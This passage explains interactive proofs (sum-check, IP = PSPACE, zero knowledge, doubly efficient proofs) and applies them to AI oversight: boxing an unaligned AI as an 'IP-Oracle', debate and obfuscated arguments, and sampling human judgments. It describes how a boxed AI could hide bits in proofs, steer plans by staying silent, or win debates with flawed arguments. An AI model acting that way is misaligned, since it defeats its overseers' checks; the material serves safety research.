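Extra rounds help if the leak is partial, but no number of rounds is enough if Merlin sees every coin. Suppose he learns the coin in 90 percent of rounds, at random, and guesses in the others. He is then right 95 percent of the time and has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 rounds. Arthur would need 270 rounds to bring that chance below one in a million. Arthur can reduce the risk of a leak by running the verifier on a separate machine with its own source of randomness, but he cannot calculate the chance that Merlin has found a way to learn the coins that Arthur did not think of.

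### Proving the same claim with public coins

In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that Arthur does not need to keep his coin tosses secret. Merlin instead proves that a certain set is large, and Arthur shows him every toss.

Arthur can produce one collection of graphs by renaming the vertices of G in every possible way, and another by doing the same to H. If G and H are isomorphic, the two collections are identical. Otherwise, they have no graphs in common, so together they contain more graphs than either does alone.

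Symmetry complicates the count because different renamings can produce the same graph. A four-vertex star has 24 renamings but only four distinct versions, one for each possible centre. We can correct for this by counting each version once for every renaming that leaves it unchanged, including the one that does nothing. A star has six of these symmetries because its three outer vertices can swap names in six ways, so the total is 4 × 6 = 24. The triangle with a separate vertex also has four versions with six symmetries each. For any graph with n vertices, the number of versions times the number of symmetries is n!.

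Let S be the set of all these entries, each consisting of a renamed graph and one of its symmetries. S has 48 entries for the triangle and the star, and 24 for two stars. In general, S has 2·n! entries if the graphs differ and n! if they don't, so Merlin can prove that they differ by proving that S has the larger size.

Nobody could list S for large graphs, so Arthur samples it with a hash function, a rule that assigns every possible entry to one of a fixed number of buckets. He chooses the rule at random from a family in which any two entries land in buckets independently of each other. With 96 buckets for the four-vertex graphs, a round goes as follows:

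1. Arthur picks a hash function and a bucket at random and announces both.
2. Merlin sends an entry of S that falls in that bucket, if there is one, along with a renaming that turns G or H into the graph in the entry.
3. Arthur checks the renaming, the symmetry and the bucket.

If S has 24 entries, they fill at most 24 of the 96 buckets, so Merlin succeeds at most 25 percent of the time. If S has 48 entries, the chosen bucket contains half an entry on average. Correcting for entries that share a bucket subtracts at most 1,128/96², or about 0.12, because there are 1,128 possible pairs. The bucket is therefore occupied at least 37 percent of the time. Arthur repeats the round and accepts if Merlin succeeds in more than 31 percent of the rounds. After about 1,500 rounds, the chance of either kind of mistake is below one in a million. For larger graphs he uses about 4·n! buckets, and the percentages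 stay roughly the same.

Seeing Arthur's coin tosses does not help Merlin here, because if the bucket is empty, he has no valid entry to send. The only requirement is that Arthur toss his coins after the two graphs are fixed, since Merlin could otherwise choose graphs to suit the coins.

The public version needs far more rounds than the blind test and is much harder for an honest Merlin. He has to search up to 2·n! entries for one that falls in a particular bucket, whereas in the blind test he only has to recognize which of two graphs he is looking at. An all-powerful Merlin can do both, but a real AI might manage the blind test and fail the public one. Keeping the coin flip secret can therefore be worthwhile, even though the theory does not require it.

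Goldwasser and Sipser proved that the same idea works for every interactive proof with private coins, though it adds two messages. Arthur is likely to accept a claim exactly when most of his possible coin sequences lead him to accept it. Merlin can therefore prove that the set of accepting sequences is large instead of answering hidden questions.

For graphs, this puts the claim "G and H differ" in AM, so Merlin can prove it in a single reply to public coins. The result is also the main evidence that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete, that is, not among the hardest problems in NP. If it were NP-complete, Merlin could also prove in a single reply that a road map has no tour through every town, which complexity theorists think is very unlikely.

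### What Arthur learns from the proof

The blind test convinces Arthur that the graphs differ without giving him any idea why. An honest Merlin tells him only which graph he picked, which he already knew. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff named this property zero knowledge. A proof is zero-knowledge if Arthur could have produced a record of the conversation on his own, in polynomial time and with the same probabilities. In the blind test he can do this by tossing the coins, renaming the graphs and filling in Merlin's answers himself. Aaronson points out that Arthur therefore cannot use the record to convince anyone else. The public-coin version can fail to be zero-knowledge, because Merlin may send a symmetry of G that Arthur could not have found.

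The blind test is zero-knowledge only if Arthur also follows the rules. If he sends a graph he found somewhere else, he may learn from Merlin's answer whether it matches G or H. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson prevented this with a longer protocol in which Arthur first has to show that he made K from G or H himself.

They also found a zero-knowledge proof for every claim that has a short certificate. The prover scrambles the certificate, encrypts it piece by piece, and decrypts a few pieces that Arthur chooses at random. Arthur can check those pieces but cannot reconstruct the certificate unless he breaks the encryption. The prover in this protocol only needs to know a certificate, so it does not have to be all-powerful.

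Zero knowledge protects Merlin's secrets from Arthur, but its definition covers only an honest Merlin, so it does not stop a dishonest one from sending Arthur whatever the channel allows. In the blind test, each reply is a single bit and only one value is correct, so Merlin cannot hide a message in a proof that Arthur accepts. He can still choose when, if ever, to give his first wrong answer, which lets him send one of 21 signals, or less than five bits. Arthur can reduce this to one bit if his program reports only the final verdict. The public-coin version gives Merlin more room, because he sends whole graphs and renamings and can choose among the entries when a bucket holds several. Arthur's program would have to check these messages and delete them without showing them to him, as in Wyeth's channel for mathematical proofs.

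### Faster algorithms for graph isomorphism

Arthur rarely needs Merlin's help with the graphs that come up in practice. Software such as Brendan McKay's Nauty compares most of them quickly, as *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) notes. In the worst case, though, the best known algorithm for decades took roughly 2^√n steps.

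In November 2015 Babai announced an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent of n grows only as fast as some power of log n. He retracted the claim in January 2017 because of an error found after a year of close scrutiny, according to Nautilus' *Complexity Theory Problem Strikes Back* (2017). Nautilus' *Graph Isomorphism Vanquished Again* reports that he repaired the proof within days and that Harald Helfgott, the mathematician who had found the error, confirmed the repair. The episode fits Babai and Moran's 1988 warning about long proofs.

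Helfgott bounded the corrected algorithm's running time by exp(O((log n)³)), where O stands for an unspecified constant factor. In November 2026, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz lowered the bound to exp(O((log n)²)), or n^O(log n), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*. An earlier preprint had stated the same bound, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz describe an infinite family of graphs on which one of its tests fails.

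These algorithms also shorten the conventional proof that two graphs differ. Merlin can send a complete record of a run, and Arthur can check it line by line. The record is far shorter than a list of all n! matchings, but its length still grows faster than any polynomial.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. AI systems have recently settled many old problems in the field, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from an unreleased OpenAI model, and none includes such an algorithm. One would let Arthur compare any two graphs without Merlin. The blind test would remain just as sound, because a lying Merlin fails when he has no information about the coin, however easily he can compare graphs.

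## The sum-check protocol and the limit of what one prover can prove

For the blind test, Arthur needs something he can disguise, which most claims do not give him. Until the end of 1989, theorists generally believed that interactive proofs could prove little beyond NP. They did not expect a protocol for proving that a hard problem has *no* solution, for example that a road map has no tour through every town. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) describe this belief in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* and refute it with a method that lets Merlin prove how many solutions a problem has. He can then show that no tour exists by proving that the number of tours is zero.

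### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The simplest form of the method is the sum-check protocol, which Arthur can use to check how many settings of a logical formula's variables make it true. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula "(x1 or x2) and x3" is true for three of the eight possible settings of x1, x2 and x3: 011, 101 and 111. Arthur can list eight settings himself, but a formula with 300 variables has 2^300 of them, a 91-digit number.

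Arthur first replaces the formula with a polynomial. Computer scientists call this step arithmetization, and *Lecture Notes 22* gives three rules for it:

- "A and B" becomes A × B.
- "not A" becomes 1 − A.
- "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), which equals A + B − AB.

The example becomes F(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2) × x3. When every variable is 0 or 1, F equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum of F over all eight settings is the number of settings that make the formula true.

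F also has values at points where the formula is not defined, such as x1 = 5, and Arthur uses these points to catch lies. He does all arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101, so every number is an integer from 0 to 100. The prime must be larger than any possible count, because otherwise a false count could have the same remainder as the true one.

### Checking the count

Merlin claims that the count is 3. The protocol then fixes one variable per round.

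1. Merlin adds up F over all settings of x2 and x3 but leaves x1 as an unknown X. He sends the result, X + 1. Arthur checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed count, and they do, since 1 + 2 = 3. He then picks a random number from 0 to 100 and gets 5. The value of X + 1 at 5 is 6, so Merlin must now show that F adds up to 6 when x1 is 5.
2. Merlin leaves x2 as the unknown and sends 5 − 4X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6. Arthur picks 7, where the value is −23, or 78 modulo 101. The new claim is that F adds up to 78 when x1 is 5 and x2 is 7.
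3. Merlin sends 78X. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 78. Arthur picks 10, where the value is 780, or 73 modulo 101.
4. No variables are left, so Arthur computes F(5, 7, 10) himself. It is (5 + 7 − 35) × 10 = −230, which is also 73 modulo 101, and he accepts.

Arthur evaluated F once instead of eight times, and he never had to add more than two numbers at a time. He uses the formula only in this final evaluation, which he can do because he has the whole formula. When a computation depends on a person's judgment, he doesn't have the whole formula.

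### Why a lie has to continue

Suppose Merlin claims that the count is 4. He cannot send the true polynomial X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 and Arthur would reject at once. He sends 2X + 1 instead, whose values add up to 4. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0. If Arthur picks any other value, Merlin has to defend another false claim in the next round. The table compares the two runs, which use the same random numbers.

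| Arthur's pick | Honest Merlin sends | Next claim | Lying Merlin sends | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | X + 1 | 6 | 2X + 1 | 11 |
| 7 | 5 − 4X | 78 | X + 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 78X | 73 | 12X | 19 |

At the end Arthur computes 73 from the formula, finds that Merlin has committed himself to 19, and rejects.

Merlin can get away with the lie only if one of his false polynomials agrees with the true one at the point Arthur picks, after which he can tell the truth for the rest of the conversation. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so the chance of agreement is at most 1/101 in each round and at most 3/101 over three rounds. A Merlin who plays perfectly succeeds with probability 1 − (100/101)³, or 2.94 percent, just under that bound.

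The same argument covers larger formulas. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so with n variables and a prime p, the soundness error is at most nd/p. Arthur can make this as small as he likes by choosing a larger prime. For example, if a formula is a list of conditions on 300 variables and each variable appears in at most 20 conditions, F has degree at most 20 in each variable. With a prime near 2^301, a false count passes with probability below 1 in 10^86, and Merlin's messages total only about 240 kilobytes.

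Merlin must not know Arthur's numbers before he commits himself, though they don't have to stay secret afterward. If he knew that Arthur would pick 5 in the first round, he could claim a count of 4 and send 57X + 24. Its values at 0 and 1 sum to 105, which is 4 modulo 101, as claimed. Its value at 5 is 309, which is 6 modulo 101. Since 6 is also the true value at 5, Merlin could answer honestly from then on, and Arthur would accept the wrong count.

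An advisor also has very little room to hide a message in a sum-check proof. The formula, the prime and Arthur's earlier picks determine the one correct polynomial in each round, and Merlin almost certainly fails if he sends any other. In the public-coin protocol for graphs, he could often choose among several valid replies.

### From counting to games

Lund and colleagues first found the method for a different counting problem, the permanent of a matrix. Suppose a table records which of N boys and N girls would agree to dance together. Its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone with a willing partner. This number can be computed from the permanents of smaller tables, so one claim about a large table becomes several claims about smaller ones. To keep the number of claims from growing, Arthur takes two tables, C and D, and asks Merlin for the permanent of C + X(D − C) as a polynomial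 in X. Its value at X = 0 must match Merlin's claim about C, and its value at X = 1 must match his claim about D. Arthur then picks a random X, which leaves him with one claim instead of two. If either original claim was false, the new one almost certainly is too.

Counting is enough to prove any claim that an instance of an NP problem has no solution, and any claim in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes above NP. The number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, and this is probably unavoidable. Lund and colleagues point out that a protocol for the permanent with a fixed number of rounds would collapse the hierarchy to one of its lower levels, which few theorists expect.

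Adi Shamir extended the method within two weeks. Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, dates the two results to 13 and 26 December 1989. Shamir's version handles claims in which "there is" and "for every" alternate, such as claims about games. In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The claim that the first player can win from some position means that there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, until the first player connects their two sides. Each move fills a cell, so a game on an n by n board lasts at most n² moves.

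Arithmetization extends to these phrases. "There is an x" becomes the sum of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "for every x" becomes their product. The whole statement is true exactly when the final number is not zero. Take the statement "there is an x1 such that, for every x2, there is an x3 that makes the example formula true". The sum over x3 is x1 + x2 − x1x2. The values of this at x2 = 0 and x2 = 1 are x1 and 1, and their product is x1. The sum over x1 is 0 + 1 = 1, so the statement is true. (The first player should set x1 to 1.)

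Each product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after 30 products the degree can exceed a billion, and Merlin could not write the polynomial down. But the original variables only take the values 0 and 1, so a straight line with the same values at those two points can replace any polynomial. For example, 2X can replace X² + X, because both are 0 at X = 0 and 2 at X = 1. Merlin must prove each replacement correct, which takes one more round. A statement with 100 variables needs at most 5,150 rounds in total. Shamir kept the degree low with extra variables instead, and Alexander Shen later introduced the replacement step.

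Shamir's protocol reaches all of PSPACE because any computation with limited memory can be turned into such a game. Suppose Merlin claims that a program gets from state A to state B within 2^k steps. This is true if the program can get from A to some halfway state M, and from M to B, within 2^(k−1) steps each. Merlin names M, Arthur picks one half at random, and after k rounds the claim covers a single step. A program with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states, so m rounds are enough even if it runs for 2^m steps. On its own, this game would rarely catch a lie, because Merlin can confine the lie to one half in each round and Arthur would have to pick that half every time. The polynomials let Arthur check both halves at once.

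### The limit for a single prover

Arthur cannot check answers to problems outside PSPACE with one prover, whatever protocol he uses. *Lecture Notes 22* explains why with a tree of every conversation Arthur and Merlin could have about a claim. Each path ends in 1 if Arthur accepts and 0 if he rejects. We work back from the ends, taking the average wherever Arthur tosses coins and the maximum wherever Merlin replies. The number at the root is the best chance any Merlin has of getting the claim accepted. It is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false, so we can compute it to decide the claim without Merlin. For the false claim that the example formula has four solutions, the number at the root would be 2.94 percent.

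The tree is enormous, but a computer can work through it one path at a time, keeping only the current path and some running totals. This takes polynomial memory, because Arthur has time only for a conversation of polynomial length. Any property that one prover can prove to him is therefore in PSPACE. Mittmann credits this direction to Christos Papadimitriou's 1983 work, two years before the first papers on interactive proofs. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, combines the two directions to show that a polynomial-time verifier can check exactly what a prover with polynomial memory can prove.

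A more intelligent Merlin could not prove more, because the tree already assumes the best possible Merlin. No protocol lets him prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts, because Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide whether programs halt, however much memory it has. But if a program has a fixed amount of memory, Merlin can prove whether it will ever print a certain password, even if it could run for longer than the age of the universe. For games, what he can prove depends roughly on their length. He probably cannot prove who wins chess on ever larger boards with no cap on the number of moves, but he can if the cap is polynomial in the size of the board, because the problem is then in PSPACE.

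Babai, Fortnow and Lund used the same algebra to show that Arthur can check certificates of exponential length, without reading them in full, if he has two provers instead of one and they cannot communicate. The provers must be unable to coordinate their answers once the questions begin, which would be hard to guarantee for two copies of one AI system.

### What honesty costs Merlin

Arthur has little to do in these results, but an honest Merlin may face an impossible amount of work. For the formula with 300 variables, Merlin must add up F over 2^299 settings to compute his first message. A computer that added 10^18 terms a second would need more than 10^64 years.

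Merlin can also know the right answer but be unable to prove it. Suppose a clever search has convinced him that the formula has no solutions. If Arthur then asks for the sum of F with x1 set to 5, the search does not help, because x1 can only be 0 or 1 in the formula. In the protocol for the permanent, however, Arthur asks only about permanents of other matrices, so a machine that can compute permanents can also prove its answers. Lund and colleagues use this to check an untrusted program by putting it in Merlin's place.

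Aharonov and Vazirani describe the same problem for an ordinary computer checking a quantum one. A counting protocol would cover everything a quantum computer can do, but its questions are probably too hard for the quantum computer to answer. They also describe a protocol with questions the quantum computer can answer, but Arthur has to store and exchange a few quantum bits.

*A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) notes that in the older protocols, the honest prover never needs more than polynomial memory but may need more than polynomial time, even when a computer can solve the problem quickly. An advisor might therefore find an answer quickly but be unable to prove it in any practical amount of time.

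In *Delegating Computation*, first presented in 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) solved this problem for many ordinary computations. Their proofs are doubly efficient, meaning that the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than the computation takes. They call their prover a "muggle", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. The guarantee holds even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power, so it is stronger than that of an interactive argument.

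Their protocol treats a computation as a circuit, a stack of layers in which each gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer below. Arthur starts with Merlin's claim about the output, turns it into a claim about the layer below, and repeats this until he reaches the input, which he has. Consider a simplified version for a tiny circuit with inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5. One layer computes 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20, and the output is their sum, 26. All arithmetic is again modulo 101.

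1. Merlin claims 26 and sends 6 + 14X, the line whose values at 0 and 1 are the two products. Arthur checks that they add up to 26 and picks 3. The line's value there is 48, which should equal −2 times the first product plus 3 times the second.
2. Arthur turns each pair of numbers into a line as well. The left-hand inputs, 2 and 4, become 2 + 2Y, the right-hand inputs, 3 and 5, become 3 + 2Y, and the weights −2 and 3 become 5Y − 2. Merlin multiplies the three lines and sends the result, 20Y³ + 42Y² + 10Y − 12.
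3. Arthur checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are −12 and 60, add up to 48. He picks 2, where the value is 336, or 33 modulo 101.
4. He works out the three lines at 2 from the inputs and gets 8, 6 and 7. Their product is also 336, so he accepts.

This is more work than two multiplications, but for a layer with a million products in a similarly regular pattern, each sum-check takes about 20 rounds, because 20 variables are enough to number a million gates. In a deeper circuit, the values 6 and 7 would belong to a layer that Arthur has not computed, so Merlin would state them. Arthur would then merge the two claims into one claim about a random point on the line through their two points, much as he does with permanents, and move down another layer.

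For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and d layers, Merlin's time as the prover is polynomial in S, and Arthur's time as the verifier is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. Arthur saves a lot of time when a computation is wide and shallow, like a simulation that thousands of processors can share. When each step depends on the one before, d is close to S and Arthur may save no time. He also needs a short description of how the gates connect. Without one, he has to study the whole circuit in advance, which takes about as long as running it, and he can safely use what he learned for only one proof.

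Doubly efficient proofs suit an advisor whose answer comes from a long calculation that Arthur can specify exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of volunteers who use their home computers to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A dishonest volunteer could report that a recording contains no such signs, and the project could ask for a proof. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that these proofs do not carry over directly to calculations that consult human judgment or an external database.

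### The IP-Oracle proposal

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes putting an unaligned AI in Merlin's place. It responds to an argument that humanity will not survive the invention of superintelligent AI. According to that argument, people who have only an unaligned AI cannot use it for a "pivotal act", an act that stops everyone else from building unaligned AI, so someone will eventually run an unaligned AI and destroy humanity. The post suggests that interactive proofs might make such an act possible.

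The AI runs in a box with a program that plays Arthur. People send in a question with a mathematically exact yes or no answer, and the AI tries to prove the answer to the program. As in Wyeth's channel for mathematical proofs, only the program's verdict leaves the box. If the program only checks certificates, the system is called an NP-Oracle. If the program can also question the AI, the system is called an IP-Oracle, and it can in principle settle any question in PSPACE.

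One reader objected that a yes-or-no answer is of little use to someone who wants a design, because a proof that some machine meets a specification does not tell you how to build it. Reading the AI's certificate is also unsafe, because a specification usually has many solutions and the AI could pick a harmful one. The author proposes asking for one particular solution, the alphabetically first among the shortest, and extracting it bit by bit.

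For the formula "(x1 or x2) and x3", the program first asks whether any solution starts with 0. The AI answers yes and proves it with a certificate, which the program checks and deletes. The program then asks whether any solution starts with 00. The AI answers no and proves by sum-check that the count is zero, so the second bit is 1. The AI also answers no for 010, so the solution is 011. The formula has three solutions, but the AI could not control which one the program found. An NP-Oracle could not do this, because it has no general way to confirm a "no".

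A design of a million bits takes about a million such questions. The soundness errors add up, so each has to be below 1 in 10^12 to keep the total below one in a million, which only requires a larger prime. The AI can still influence the result by stopping at a point of its choice. If the program releases the design only when it is complete, the AI can decide only whether the design comes out at all.

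This rule improves safety. If one valid design in a million has a hidden flaw, an AI free to choose could always supply a flawed one, while the alphabetical rule would select one only by chance. The rule is less reassuring if flawed designs tend to be shorter, perhaps because they omit a safety catch that the specification should have required.

### Which questions to ask

The author thinks the main obstacle to the plan's usefulness is that the questions people care about lack mathematical definitions. The post sorts candidate questions by whether an IP-Oracle could answer them and whether the answers would be enough for a pivotal act.

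Proofs of theorems, security holes, broken ciphers, and software and hardware that meet a specification are all "pretty clearly possible" but probably not pivotal. They would bring money and power, and the author warns that news of them would probably attract more investment in AI. AI systems have since begun to find such things without a box of this kind, including an attack on the HAWK signature scheme.

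The author thinks machines built from individual molecules would clearly be pivotal. Because mathematical laws describe chemistry, it might be possible to specify such a machine, but the author does not claim to know how hard that would be. Writing a specification detailed enough to trust could turn out to be most of the design work. The oracle would also prove only that the machine works in the mathematical model, so acting on a correct answer could still be unsafe.

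People could also use the oracle to improve AI itself. It might find more powerful components, which the author thinks is probably possible but not pivotal. A more interesting use is to replace neural networks with programs that people can understand. Engineers train a network by adjusting its numbers to reduce a measure of error. An IP-Oracle could instead search for the program with the lowest error among, say, all short programs made of separate modules. The boxed AI could not slip in a malicious program, because it would not get to choose which program is returned. But a program chosen for its low error may still behave badly in situations that the error measure did not cover, so people would have to read and understand it. The plan therefore needs a mathematical definition of an understandable program, and the author leaves open whether one exists.

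### The author's reservations

The author is most concerned about the AI's freedom to stay silent, calling it "a potentially fatal obstacle" because the AI could use it to steer people's plans, as Wyeth's advisor could. One response is to run several AIs on problems of varying difficulty and stop using any that seem to hold back. This works only if people can judge the difficulty of problems they can't solve themselves. The other response, similar to Wyeth's, is to fix in advance which question will follow each possible answer. The AI could then no longer influence people's choices along the way, but they would have to plan the whole project before learning anything from it, and the AI could still choose among the planned branches. As with Wyeth's channel, results would also have to come out at a fixed time, and the author would treat a late answer as no answer.

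The author was also unsure how much extra work the AI would have to do to produce the proofs. The proof that IP equals PSPACE shows that polynomial memory is enough for the prover, which the author calls "not much of an upper limit". The worry is justified, because every "no" in the extraction procedure requires a sum-check over all the remaining possibilities, and with a few hundred unknown bits no physical computer could do this by adding up the terms. The doubly efficient proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues help only if the AI reached its "no" by a calculation of manageable size that people can write down as a circuit. An AI that reached it by mathematical insight would do better to write a formal proof that no solution exists, which a simple program can check. The bit-by-bit extraction works equally well with such proofs. For questions of practical size, a boxed AI might therefore deliver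 most of its useful answers through the NP-Oracle, and it might be unable to deliver a "no" that has no short proof.

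## Advice that depends on human judgment

In the last step of a sum-check proof, Arthur evaluates the formula himself, which he can't do when the formula depends on what a person thinks. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Only people can say whether a passage means what it should, and errors as small as a misplaced comma have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Experts could read every line, but that would cost far too much if the developer needs verdicts on thousands of drafts to train the model.

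Suppose Merlin drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses. A lawyer can answer one yes-or-no question about each clause, such as whether it matches what her client agreed to, and a fixed rule turns her answers into a verdict. Merlin claims that the contract passes, and he can predict the lawyer's answers well enough to work out the verdict without her. Arthur doesn't trust Merlin's predictions, but the lawyer's time is expensive, so he wants to ask her as little as possible.

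Theorists treat the lawyer as an oracle, a function O that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. Arthur and Merlin can query the oracle but can't see how it reaches its answers. The same model covers a web search or a laboratory test.

### Why sum-check fails with an oracle

Suppose a contract has eight clauses, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, and let O(x1, x2, x3) be 1 if the lawyer approves of that clause and 0 otherwise. The number of approvals is the sum of O over the eight settings. If Arthur used sum-check to verify this sum and his random picks were 5, 7 and 10, as in the earlier example, he would need the value of O(5, 7, 10) at the end. The contract has no such clause for the lawyer to judge.

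Arthur could define a value for her at (5, 7, 10) by using the only polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable that matches her eight answers. That value is a weighted sum of the answers. Clause 000 has weight (1 − 5)(1 − 7)(1 − 10) = −216, clause 111 has weight 5 × 7 × 10 = 350, and none of the eight weights is zero, even modulo 101. Arthur therefore needs all eight answers to compute the value, so he saves nothing. If Merlin supplies the value instead, Arthur cannot check it.

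A result about proofs relativizes if it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Shamir's theorem that one prover can prove everything in PSPACE does not relativize, because it is false for almost every oracle that gives random answers.

*How to Avoid Debate* quotes a general lesson from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The team calls this a heuristic and allows exceptions. It applies when the verifier is something like a person, whom nobody can write down as a formula. A stronger verifier, such as a program that checks mathematically exact answers, can use techniques that do not relativize. The team would welcome a counterexample, because such techniques are often more powerful. It also warns that relativizing is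 not enough, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machine's intuition.

### Why Arthur cannot always skip questions

A succinct argument is an interactive argument much shorter than the computation it verifies. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that when an oracle is a random function, no succinct argument can cover every computation that queries it. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the intuition that if the output depends on every one of the oracle's answers, Arthur has to check them all.

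For example, suppose the lawyer must approve all 10,000 clauses of the contract, and Arthur has a protocol that always accepts a perfect contract but asks her only 100 questions. Each run covers at most 1 percent of the clauses, so when she approves everything, there must be some clause that Arthur asks about in at most 1 percent of runs. Now suppose a different lawyer objects to that clause alone, and Merlin sends the same messages as before. Arthur sees a difference only if he asks about that clause, so he accepts a bad contract at least 99 percent of the time.

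This argument works for any messages the two might exchange. Arthur would have to ask at least 6,667 questions to bring the error down to 1/3. Cryptography doesn't help him, because Merlin needs no more computing power to lie than to prove a true claim.

To ask fewer questions, Arthur needs a second prover, a rule that depends less on any single answer, or an oracle with more structure. Other protocols let him rewind the prover or have the oracle sign its answers.

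### Debate between two provers

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a person judges. Debate fixes a flaw in the halving game that Shamir's polynomials replaced. In that game, Arthur picks a half of the computation at random, so he usually misses the lie. In debate, an opponent who knows where the lie is can tell him which half to pick.

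Suppose the lawyer would object only to clause 6,200, and Merlin claims that she would object to none.

1. Merlin says that there are no objections in the first 5,000 clauses. The opponent agrees, so the lie must be in the second half.
2. Merlin says that there are none in the first 7,500 either. The opponent disagrees, so they turn to clauses 5,001 to 7,500.
3. They keep halving the range, and after at most 14 rounds they disagree about a single clause. Arthur asks the lawyer about it, and she objects.

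Arthur now needs one question instead of 6,667. He never asks about a clause that doesn't exist, because the debate uses no polynomials. The method works for any computation with limited memory, so two competing provers can settle any problem in PSPACE with any oracle.

The original proposal put no limit on how much computing the honest debater might need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debates, in which the honest debater does little more work than the computation takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. In the simplest version, one debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a step, and Arthur checks only that step.

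Because people often disagree, the protocol also treats a judgment as a probability. In one example, an AI reviews studies on caffeine and learning and excludes one, claiming that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If the opponent disputes that figure, Arthur asks a sample of people. The guarantee holds only if small errors in such probabilities have little effect on the result. If an error of one percentage point in each probability can move the chance that the result is "yes" by at most K points, the number of judgments grows with K². With the published constants, Arthur needs about 20 million judgments of the disputed step even when K is 1, so the theorem shows how the number of judgments grows but is far from a practical method.

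In this scheme, people judge debates only during training. Once the AIs are in use, they still debate, but users trust the first AI's answer unless the second points out a flaw. Users are therefore protected only if training has produced a second AI that finds and reports flaws.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate requires more of the provers than a single-prover proof does. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that the two AIs must be equally able and have a reason to oppose each other, and that one of them must be truthful. The 2018 paper that introduced debate had already noted that honesty wins only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

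Experiments with people showed how relying on human judgment can fail. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described debates about physics problems that Beth Barnes organized at OpenAI. The judges had not seen the problems in context and had to rely on the debaters. Barnes found several ways for dishonest debaters to win and changed the rules to stop them, but one remained. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

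Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. For example, an argument might have 1,000 steps, one of them false, and an honest debater who can't tell which. If the debater picks a step at random for Arthur to check, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the step is true and Arthur sides with the liar. Irving said that nobody has a good solution and that other methods in which AIs help to supervise AIs could have the same problem.

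Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by limiting its theorems to computations that the honest debater can redo and that people could check in full, given enough time. An AI that reaches a correct answer by intuition may have no record of steps for people to check.

In a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of finding the flaw. According to AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, this avoids obfuscated arguments, but the opponent needs more computing power than the prover, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if several independent pieces of evidence support its conclusion, so that the conclusion still holds when one of them is slightly wrong.

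### Checking a sample of the judgments

A similar assumption lets Arthur do without the second prover. In July 2026, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi of MIT published *How to Avoid Debate*, which gives protocols for robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, if the oracle gives 10,000 judgments and ε is 1 percent, changing up to 100 of them must not change the output.

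The rule that every clause must be right is not robust, since one objection reverses the verdict. Replace it with a pass mark of 9,500 approvals, and suppose the lawyer would approve fewer than 9,400 clauses. Merlin then needs more than 100 false answers to reach the pass mark, and Arthur can find them by sampling:

1. Merlin lists all 10,000 questions with the answers he predicts, and sends Arthur a short fingerprint of the list.
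2. He proves that he has a list with that fingerprint, that it contains the questions the rule calls for, and that its answers add up to a pass.
3. Arthur picks 200 entries at random. Merlin reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint.
4. Arthur asks the lawyer those 200 questions and rejects if any of her answers differs from Merlin's.

If more than 1 percent of the answers are false, the chance that 200 random checks miss them all is below 0.99^200, or 13.4 percent. With 1,375 checks, the chance is below one in a million. Those checks still cover a seventh of the contract, but the number of checks needed depends only on ε. A contract with a million clauses would also need 1,375 if its verdict were equally robust.

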